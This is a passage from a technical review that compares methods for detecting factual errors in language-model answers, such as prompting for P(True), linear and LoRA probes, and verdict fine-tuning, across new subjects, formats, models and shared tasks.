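| SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy with counted answers | Text, with enough randomness for answers to vary |
| P(True) | Token probabilities |
| Linear or neural probe | Hidden states |
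| LoRA probe, verdict fine-tuning | The weights, to train and run an adapter |

Valentin and colleagues point out that when a service hides its token probabilities, a user can still estimate P(True) by asking for the verdict many times and counting the answers. If a model answers "True" 33 times out of 100, its P(True) is about 0.33, give or take 5 percentage points. This takes 100 verdicts per claim instead of one, so the method loses much of its speed.

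Sampling methods fail if the service always returns the most probable answer, because all the samples are the same. They would agree even if the model gave that answer only a slightly higher probability than the alternatives.

One model can check an answer that another model wrote. A user can copy text from a closed service into an open model and run a probe or an adapter there, if the detector works on another model's answers. The open model then has to process the text from the beginning, so even a linear probe needs a full pass. In the 500-token example, that takes 8 trillion operations instead of 4 million.

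## Do the detectors work on new subjects, formats and models?

A detector may have to work on text unlike its training data. Subjects and question formats change, companies keep updating their models, and some users check a closed service's answers with an open model. P(True) should lose little accuracy from these changes, because only its threshold depends on labelled examples. A probe or a fine-tuned model can lose more, because it may have learned patterns that hold only in its training data.

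### New subjects

Qin and colleagues trained detectors on LongFact claims and tested them on claims from biographies, all written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table compares their balanced accuracies with those of detectors trained on biographies:

| Method | Trained on biographies | Trained on LongFact | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict fine-tuning | 78.2% | 74.7% | 3.5 points |
| Probe | 77.0% | 71.1% | 5.9 points |
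| P(True), no training | 72.3% | 72.3% | none |

The probe scored slightly below P(True), so training on LongFact apparently gave it no advantage on biographies. Fine-tuning still beat P(True), but by only 2.4 points. In the main comparison, the untrained model scored 74.8% on biographies when it reasoned before giving its verdict. A user without labelled biographies could therefore have done as well by prompting the untrained model to reason first, although each check would have taken more compute.

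Part of the loss may come from the thresholds. P(True) has the same score here as in the main comparison, which suggests that it kept a threshold chosen on biographies. If the trained detectors used thresholds from LongFact, they were at a disadvantage that choosing new thresholds on a few labelled biographies might remove. Azaria and Mitchell's probe, for example, gained 7 points on a new kind of text when only its threshold changed.

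This was also a fairly mild change of subject, since LongFact already covers 38 subject areas and the same model wrote, split and labelled the claims in both sets.

The linear and LoRA probes that Obeso and colleagues trained both had slightly higher AUROC on HealthBench's medical questions than on LongFact. The training prompts already included medical topics, so HealthBench mainly tested the probes on a new source of questions rather than a new subject.

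Mathematics is further from the training data. Solutions to MATH problems contain few names or dates to check, so Obeso and colleagues gave each solution its highest token score and tested whether this predicted a wrong final answer. With the 8B model, AUROC was only about 0.01 lower than on LongFact for both kinds of probe. The researchers suggest that the probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness than they were trained to detect.

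The probe could also do well on these problems by detecting uncertainty, since semantic entropy was about as good as the linear probe with the 8B model. Length could help too, because the scoring rule takes the highest score in a solution, which tends to be higher when there are more scores. If the model writes longer solutions to problems it gets wrong, this rule alone would separate some of the errors from correct solutions.

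Kapoor and colleagues had almost no questions from the social sciences in their training data, yet their fine-tuned detectors did about as well on these subjects as on others. They also tried a task that was completely absent from training, judging whether a model's computer programs would pass a set of tests. These are the results on 62 easy programming problems:

| Model | Correct programs | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, fine-tuned | ECE, P(True) | ECE, fine-tuned |
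|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.46 |

Fine-tuning improved the ranking for all three models but improved calibration for only one. The Llama result is weak evidence because only two of the 62 programs (3.2%) were correct. Still, a detector can evidently help choose which answers to check first even when its probabilities are no longer realistic.

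The ranking may also carry over because fine-tuned detectors pick up on how consistently the model answers. On subjects unlike their training data, the detectors that Yax and colleagues studied mostly tracked this consistency, so they would miss errors that the model makes confidently.

### New formats

Question format can matter even when the subject stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues trained detectors on multiple-choice questions and tested them on open-ended ones, and vice versa. Verdict fine-tuning did almost as well after the switch as on the format it was trained for, and often better than P(True). Moving from multiple-choice to open-ended questions was harder than the reverse.

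The probe trained on multiple-choice questions did not transfer successfully to open-ended ones. A fine-tuned detector trained only on multiple-choice questions even beat a probe trained on open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues give these results in a chart without exact values, but fine-tuning clearly handled the change of format better than the probe did.

They also tested questions with no known answer, from a dataset called SelfAware. Fine-tuned models gave answers to these questions lower probabilities of being correct than P(True) did, even though they were trained only on questions with known answers. This is useful because any confident answer to such a question is suspect.

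Obeso and colleagues tested whether linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B transfer between short trivia answers and long answers. On trivia, probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on trivia. The gap was larger, about 0.10, when trivia-trained probes were tested on long answers.

A long answer contains many entities in varied contexts, and only some of these resemble short answers. A detector trained on trivia answers sees no examples of the rest, such as a date in the fourth paragraph that depends on a name in the first. The trivia test was also unusually clean because it left out borderline questions.

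The researchers expect LoRA probes to show the same pattern, because they attribute it to the data rather than the detector's size, but they did not test this. Kapoor and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning might narrow the gap. However, they studied a switch from multiple-choice to free-form answers, which is a smaller change than going from answers of a single name to answers of several paragraphs.

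In both studies, detectors trained on the less constrained format lost less performance when tested on a different format, but the less constrained formats also cost the most to label.

### When a dataset contains a shortcut

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They examined RAGTruth, a benchmark that tests whether models' answers are faithful to supplied documents. A true statement can therefore count as a hallucination if the documents don't support it. Faithfulness is different from factual accuracy, but the way the detectors failed is relevant to both.

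RAGTruth combines three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A detector that merely recognises business descriptions can therefore look good on the combined set. To see how good, Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else:

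| Detector | AUROC on all three tasks |
|---|---|
| Rule: flag every business description | 0.712 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.704 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, scored by token | 0.733 |
| ReDeEP, scored by chunk of text | 0.746 |

ReDeEP was the leading method on this benchmark. It flags answers when the model attends little to the supplied text and its layers add a lot of information from memory. The rule did nearly as well without using the answer.

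When each task was tested separately, the token version of ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and a worse-than-guessing 0.395 on business descriptions. Most of its success on the combined set must have come from telling the tasks apart. This is easy to do from hidden states because the business prompts contain data in JSON, a format with distinctive brackets and labels. A linear probe identified these prompts perfectly.

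Dubanowska and colleagues then took five detectors tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where a model answers questions about Wikipedia passages. Their AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. Four of the detectors did little better when tuned on one of RAGTruth's three tasks and tested on another, with 21 of the 24 AUROCs below 0.56.

These results may slightly understate what the detectors can do. Most of them used the layer and settings that worked best on the combined RAGTruth set, which could favour layers that identify the task over layers that carry information about errors. But the failure is consistent with Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes seldom transferred well between datasets.

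The labels are one likely reason that Obeso and colleagues' detectors, by contrast, succeeded on medical and mathematical questions. RAGTruth's labels, as the detectors used them, apply to whole answers, so a detector can use any difference between kinds of answer as a shortcut. Obeso and colleagues label individual entities. A single answer often contains both true and false ones, which a detector can't tell apart by recognising the task or topic. Bhandari and colleagues' four-class labels remove another shortcut by making answer length uninformative.

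Dubanowska and colleagues recommend narrower definitions of hallucination and methods that locate the incorrect part of an answer. They also recommend comparing every detector with a simple rule based on features of the dataset, and testing it on a dataset that was not used to tune it.

All the detectors they tested read the model's internal states. None used prompting or fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning would have transferred better. But a model fine-tuned on the same labels could also learn the shortcut of flagging every business description.

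### New models

Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models on that model's own answers, then tested it on answers from the other four. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. The detectors must therefore rely mostly on information that any of these models can extract from the text, rather than on signals available only to the model that wrote it.

Larger detectors did better on every model's answers. This may be because they encode more facts, but they also have larger adapters, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Answers from smaller models were easier to check. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model's answers may include correct facts that a smaller detector doesn't encode, which makes it hard for the detector to distinguish them from inventions.

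Two earlier studies disagree on whether models are best at evaluating their own answers. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues suggested in 2022 that they are, and linked this to self-knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues found a counterexample, in which Mistral 7B judged Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama did.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Mistral is the more capable model and could be the better judge even if Llama had some private information about its own answers. To isolate self-knowledge, researchers would have to compare judges of equal ability. Ashuach and colleagues came closer to this and found only a small advantage for a model's own hidden states. In practice, a stronger judge can more than make up for the loss of self-knowledge.

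Labelled answers from one model can also be used to train a probe for another. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. This makes sense because "Mary I became Queen of England in 1558" is false whichever model writes it.

Probes can transfer poorly between models when the label describes a model's behaviour. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) transferred linear probes between six models without using labels from the new model. They ran 600 ordinary sentences through the original model and the new one, calculated the rotation that best aligned the two sets of hidden states, and applied it to the probe's direction. When the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, logistic probes trained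 on the new model had an AUROC of 0.82, while transferred ones had 0.62. Models often differ in when they give in to a user, so labels from one were partly wrong for another.

The method worked better on TruthfulQA, where the label is whether a statement is true. The simplest transferred probes, which use the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes, had an AUROC of 0.82. Their margin above chance was 86% of that of the same kind of probe trained on the new model. However, a probe trained from scratch on about 21 labelled examples would have done as well. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining when the original texts are still available, which usually takes few resources.

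### When the answering model changes

Companies often fine-tune a model to improve its answers, which can also change how easy its errors are to detect. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, using three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and three sets of questions. They used LoRA and two related methods to train each model to give better answers to questions like those in the test, not to detect errors.

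Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points, but several ways of measuring uncertainty became much better at detecting the remaining errors. The table gives AUROCs before and after LoRA training for SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, and for a linear probe:

| Questions and model | SelfCheckGPT, before | SelfCheckGPT, after | Probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
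| TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.809 | 0.864 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.855 | 0.880 | 0.856 | 0.865 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 0.797 | 0.900 | 0.867 | 0.868 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.742 | 0.752 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| NQ-Open, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.776 | 0.819 | 0.760 | 0.727 |
| NQ-Open, Mistral-7B | 0.736 | 0.792 | 0.775 | 0.728 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.677 | 0.738 | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.611 | 0.757 | 0.736 | 0.741 |
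| SQuAD, Mistral-7B | 0.612 | 0.733 | 0.781 | 0.745 |

SelfCheckGPT improved in all nine cases. The probe improved on TriviaQA, though barely with Mistral. It got worse on NQ-Open (a set of real search questions) and gave mixed results on SQuAD. Semantic entropy and the probability of the whole answer also improved on average in every case, while measures based on the entropy of single tokens improved less consistently. Training all the model's weights instead of an adapter gave much the same pattern for the uncertainty measures.

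Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to more uniform answers. Before training, a model might answer the same question once with a name and once with a paragraph, which could make it hard to tell whether the answers agreed. After training, its answers varied less in length, so the remaining differences were more likely to be in content. The probes' mixed results fit this explanation, because they suggest that training did not consistently make correctness easier to read from the hidden states.

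To test whether short answers alone would be enough, the researchers gave the untrained Llama model examples of short answers in its prompt. This made all seven uncertainty measures slightly worse on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, but it improved all seven on SQuAD, where some were better than after LoRA training. The explanation therefore works for TriviaQA and NQ-Open, but on SQuAD a change of prompt could produce much of the gain.

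The researchers fitted a new probe to each version of the model, so their results don't show whether an old probe still works after its model changes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reused old probes, but to detect harmful requests rather than factual errors. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's outputs. On the main test set, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

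The probes still worked even though training had rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe requests by 17° to 35°. If a probe's direction is 35° off, the distance it measures between the two groups shrinks to cos 35°, or about 82% of the original, which can still be enough to separate them.

A probe for factual errors may tolerate such a loss less well, because its two groups usually overlap more already. Harmful requests also often contain alarming words, while a wrong date has no such warning signs. On Tsatsos's second test set, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so their remaining performance partly reflected how requests sound.

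To avoid this risk, an operator can keep the old model and its probe or adapter as a separate checker, and run the new model's answers through it. The update then leaves the detector's hidden states unchanged, but the task becomes cross-model detection. Every answer also needs an additional pass through the old model. If the new model has learned facts that the old one hasn't, the checker may flag more of the new model's correct claims.

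### Does fine-tuning keep its lead?

Only some of these tests compare a probe with a fine-tuned detector. Where exact scores exist, fine-tuning's lead over the probe changed as follows:

| Change | Measure | Lead without the change | Lead after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact to biographies, Llama-3-8B | Balanced accuracy | 1.2 points | 3.6 points |
| LongFact to HealthBench, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC | 0.040 | 0.040 |
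| LongFact to HealthBench, Llama-3.3-70B | AUROC | 0.038 | 0.033 |
| LongFact to MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| LongFact to MATH, Llama-3.3-70B | AUROC | 0.038 | 0.011 |

On new subjects, the lead tripled in one test (biographies), stayed about the same in three and mostly disappeared in the fifth. The biography result is the least certain. It comes from a single training run, and if its test set was about as large as LongFact's, a 3.6-point lead could amount to only 10 to 20 claims.

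On biographies, fine-tuning beat the prompting method P(True) by 5.9 points when its training claims also came from biographies, but by only 2.4 when they came from LongFact. A change of subject can therefore widen fine-tuning's lead over a probe while narrowing its lead over prompting, because P(True) involves no training and so isn't affected by a change in training data.

Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage over probing when the format changes, at least from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, where the fine-tuned model kept most of its performance and the probe did not. There is no such comparison for long answers, because Obeso and colleagues tested only linear probes across answer lengths.

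It is also unclear whether fine-tuned detectors keep their lead when the model changes. Obeso and colleagues' cross-model tests used only LoRA probes, and Hu and colleagues did not include a fine-tuned detector. An adapter may be more fragile than a linear probe when attached to updated weights, because it adjusts calculations in many layers, and the update may have changed any of them.

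## When does fine-tuning gain little or lose?

Fine-tuning performed best in the main comparisons, but how much it helps can depend on the type of fine-tuning. In an experiment on long answers, Obeso and colleagues found that LoRA probes detected errors well, while verdict fine-tuning was barely better than prompting.

### Verdicts on sentences in long answers

The researchers had a model answer a question, then asked it in a follow-up message whether a particular sentence from its answer contained a hallucination. The model had to reply "Yes" or "No". They used only sentences whose labelled entities were either all supported or all unsupported, in equal numbers.

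Without training, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia answers, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. The larger model did substantially better than the smaller one. Fine-tuning each model with LoRA to answer the same question correctly improved the scores only marginally, despite using 10,000 examples from long answers for training and testing. LoRA probes did much better on the same sentences.

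In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, by contrast, verdict fine-tuning beat P(True) by 5.6 to 9.0 points of balanced accuracy. The two tests differed in several ways:

| | Obeso and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text to judge | A sentence, after the whole conversation | A single claim on its own |
| Question | Does the sentence contain a hallucination? | Is the claim correct? |
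| Source of the labels | Claude Sonnet 4 with web search | The model under test with Google Search |
| What counts as an error | Contradicted or unverifiable entities | Contradicted claims |

Obeso and colleagues tried other formats, and prompting worked best with the full conversation. This was so even though an isolated claim may be easier to judge because it names its subject, whereas a sentence such as "He won it in 1946" depends on earlier text. The models' bias towards their own replies wouldn't explain a low AUROC either if it raised every score equally.

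The source of the labels could also matter, since labels a model gave its own training claims may be easier for it to learn than Claude's. But LoRA probes learned well from Claude's labels, so those labels can't simply have been too noisy to learn from. A shortage of examples is also unlikely to be the cause, since about 1,000 were enough for verdict fine-tuning to beat P(True) on exam questions.

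Another possible explanation is that LoRA probes receive more precise feedback, because their training labels mark which words are wrong, while verdict training gives one label for a whole sentence. The prompt may also have been unsuitable for training, since the researchers chose it for its results before fine-tuning. They suggest that adding reasoning to the training data or using more detailed guidelines might have helped.

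Neither group tested these explanations. A direct test would train both kinds of detector on the same claims and labels, once with the surrounding answer and once without it.

### Shared tasks

In a shared task, organisers give many teams the same data and rank the systems they submit. These systems differ in many ways, so the rankings can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but they cover a wider range of models and methods than the controlled comparisons.

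The first SHROOM task (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, 2024) used 4,000 outputs from systems that translate, paraphrase or define words. Five annotators judged whether a reference text supported each output. Only one of the two tracks gave teams access to the models that produced the outputs.

A fine-tuned system from the team HaRMoNEE won the track with model access at 81.3% accuracy. The organisers' baseline, a prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 74.5%. The next four teams scored between 80.5% and 80.6%, so the winner led by only about ten outputs, assuming each track had half of the 3,000 test outputs. On the other track, Halu-NLP won with 84.7% by combining several models, and HaRMoNEE came tenth with a prompted system.

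The top scores may have been close to the limit the labels allowed. Annotators split three to two on about 30% of the outputs, so a system that was right on all the others and guessed on these would score about 85%. Mickus and colleagues also found that teams with more submissions tended to rank higher, which could partly be luck. The task is only loosely related to factual errors, because a system could compare each output with a supplied text instead of recalling facts.

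The 2025 task, Mu-SHROOM, was closer to the problem of factual errors. Teams had to mark the wrong parts of language models' answers in 14 languages. The main score was intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. If the annotators mark "1558" and the system marks "in 1558", the IoU is 4/7, or 57%.

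*FiRC-NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Tufa, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) compared a fine-tuned model with three ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini. The plain prompt contained only the question and the answer to check. In the two-step version, GPT-4o-mini answered the question itself, then compared the two answers. The third version replaced GPT-4o-mini's own answer with a reference text from Perplexity, a search-based service. The fine-tuned model was XLM-R, a multilingual model that reads text but doesn't generate it, trained to label each token of an answer as right or wrong.

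The table gives IoU in percent, with averages over all 14 languages. The correlation column compares the system's probabilities with the share of annotators who marked each character, also multiplied by 100:

| Method | Average IoU | Average correlation | English IoU | Chinese IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 45.2 | 45.3 | 38.8 | 27.8 |
| Two-step prompt | 54.2 | 52.9 | 49.2 | 42.1 |
| Prompt with a searched reference | 56.8 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 41.4 |
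| Fine-tuned XLM-R | 26.0 | 11.1 | 4.1 | 43.8 |

Most of the improvement over the plain prompt came from having the model answer the question first. The searched reference added only 2.6 points of IoU on average.

Fine-tuning had the lowest IoU in every language except Chinese, where it had the highest. But even that result was poor, because marking every character as an error would have scored 47.7% in Chinese and 34.9% in English, according to *NLP_CIMAT at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Stack-Sánchez, Alvarez-Carmona and López-Monroy, 2025).

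These results provide little evidence about fine-tuning a large model to check claims. XLM-R is a different kind of model from GPT-4o-mini, and it was given only the answer, not the question. Only four of the 14 languages had training sets. Tufa and colleagues describe their fine-tuning setup as relatively simple.

Probing did badly in the same task. Stack-Sánchez and colleagues trained neural classifiers on hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B and reported results in 11 languages. In all 11, the classifier had a lower IoU than marking all the text as wrong would. It scored 17.4% in English, compared with 43.4% for a prompted GPT-4o, though the researchers caution that this comparison is unfair because the two models differ in size.

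Prompted systems also took many of the top places. The system in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) gave a prompted model text from external sources. It won in five of the 14 languages and had one of the two highest IoU scores in 11. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, used one model to mark possible errors and three others to vote on them, and came first in Arabic and Basque. However, Mo, Vorontsov and Zang (2025), in *Team Cantharellus at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, fine-tuned a model on synthetic data and reported relatively high agreement with human labels.

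Fine-tuned systems did better again in the 2026 task, on errors in image descriptions. Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* that a team that trained vision-language models with LoRA led in French, Italian and Chinese. TÜRKSAT, which led in English, entered LoRA-trained models as well as groups of prompted judges. The order is uncertain, though. When Vázquez and colleagues repeatedly resampled the English test set, the 95% interval for TÜRKSAT's rank ran from first to tenth.

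More labelled data may have helped fine-tuning recover. Teams in 2026 had about 15,200 labelled examples, or 3,800 per language. But results from the two years aren't directly comparable, because checking a description against an image differs from checking a date from memory.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

Sampling methods miss errors that a model repeats, such as always giving 1558 as the year Mary became queen. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these self-consistent errors and test whether other methods can detect them. They took a model's most probable answer to each question and sampled 15 more. They counted the most probable answer as a self-consistent error if it was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning.

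Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, tested on trivia and science questions, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models.

To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues made two sets of answers for each of four models and two datasets. One contained only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones, with equal numbers of errors and the same number of correct answers. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset:

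| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Same-dataset probe combined with a second model's probe | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy is zero for every self-consistent error, and it scored below 0.5 because some correct answers varied more than these errors did.

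The probe did best among the single-model methods, but the test setup favoured it. Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error, so the probe in the first column had seen no inconsistent errors. An ordinary training set contains both kinds, and a probe trained on both might do worse on self-consistent errors.

Adding a second model helped because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently repeated an error. The researchers gave the answers to a second model, trained another probe on its hidden states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.879 with Llama-3.1-70B as the second model. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters brought a small improvement.

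Tan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. A fine-tuned detector might learn to detect some self-consistent errors from its labels, as the probes did. But Yax and colleagues found that on unfamiliar subjects, detectors mostly tracked how consistent a model was, so fine-tuning may not help much with these errors on such subjects.

### A failed attempt to train stated confidence

Fine-tuning can also fail because of its training examples. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state better confidence estimates. The researcher pre-registered the experiment, publishing the plan and the criteria for success in advance.

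The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The confidence it should learn to state for each question depended on how many of its ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The researcher then removed every question on which the model's most common answer was wrong, to avoid training it on false answers.

This filter removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets. Of the 1,107 that remained, 963 had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by giving 95% as its confidence almost every time. The experiment failed under its pre-registered rules. On new trivia questions, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

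When the researcher put the 893 questions back and repeated the training, the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on randomly shuffled targets scored 0.501, so learning the answer format can't explain the improvement. But this second experiment was not part of the original plan, so the result needs replication.

The improved model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the questions where it said 5% and 77% of those where it said 95%, so its stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. Its accuracy remained low, at 49.7%. Linear probes on the original model had AUROCs of 0.805 at the last layer and 0.837 at a middle layer, so a probe beat fine-tuning without changing the model's answers. On MMLU exam questions, which were not in the training data, the trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC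 of only 0.616.

Despite the paper's title, the targets measured correctness, not just consistency, so producing them required a reference answer for every question. If the targets had measured only how often the ten answers agreed, the model would have learned to state high confidence in errors it made consistently.

### Strong models as prompted judges

Most direct comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning use open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model may detect errors better without fine-tuning because it has learned more facts, and it may also use search results better.

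The Mu-SHROOM results suggest that the choice of model can matter more than access to a source. Stack-Sánchez and colleagues prompted two models with and without a Wikipedia article, which they found by taking the first Wikipedia link in a Google search. These are the IoU scores in percent:

| Model | English, no article | English, with article | Spanish, no article | Spanish, with article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
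| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.9 | 32.8 | 26.7 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 45.7 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

In both languages, GPT-4o did better without the article than GPT-3.5 Turbo did with it. Both models are old, and neither was trained to reason at length before answering.

The labelling program used by Obeso and colleagues, an example of a stronger judge with web search, had a balanced accuracy of 82% on errors planted in Wikipedia passages. Their LoRA probes had a balanced accuracy of 79% to 81% on long answers, at a 10% false positive rate.

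These figures don't show which detector is better. The planted errors were probably easier to check than errors in ordinary answers, and the researchers scored the LoRA probes against the labelling program's labels. A fair comparison would test both detectors on the same claims, using labels from independent human checks.

A small fine-tuned detector could well perform worse than a much stronger prompted model, especially on obscure facts that the small model never learned. Fine-tuning might improve the stronger model too, so this result wouldn't mean that fine-tuning is ineffective. The two approaches can also be combined. Obeso and colleagues and the TÜRKSAT team both used verdicts from prompted judges to train detectors that need less compute to run.

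### Sending uncertain claims to search

A detector can also leave the claims it is unsure about to an external tool. Qin and colleagues tested this with two thresholds. The detector accepts a claim if its probability of being true, P(True), is above the upper threshold, rejects it if P(True) is below the lower one, and sends everything in between to search. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, a claim with a P(True) of 0.33 would go to search, while one with 0.05 would be rejected without a search.

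The researchers counted every claim sent to search as correctly judged. These are the balanced accuracies on LongFact with Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | One threshold | Two thresholds and search |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict after reasoning | 74.9% | 80.4% |
| Probe | 74.4% | 81.1% |
| Verdict fine-tuning | 76.1% | 82.4% |
| RATE-FT | 79.6% | 85.0% |

All four methods improved by 5.4 to 6.7 points, and fine-tuning's lead over the probe shrank from 1.7 to 1.3 points.

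A detector that sent every claim to search would score 100% under this rule. To prevent this, the researchers chose thresholds that kept ordinary balanced accuracy above 70% on the validation data. If claims sent to search count as mistakes in that calculation, the fine-tuned detector could have sent at most about 12% of claims to search, weighting true and false claims equally. The researchers don't report the actual share, so it is hard to compare how much searching each method requires.

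Real searches are also sometimes wrong. If the fine-tuned detector sent 12% of claims to search and the search was right on 82% (the labelling program's balanced accuracy on planted errors) of them, about 2 of the 6.3 points gained would be lost.

The scheme also can't correct errors that the detector accepts with confidence. If a fine-tuned model gives the false claim "Mary I became Queen of England in 1558" a P(True) of 0.95, the claim passes without a search. Self-consistent errors are especially likely to pass. An operator could catch some of them by adding a second model's score, as Tan and colleagues did, or by also running searches on a random sample of the accepted claims.
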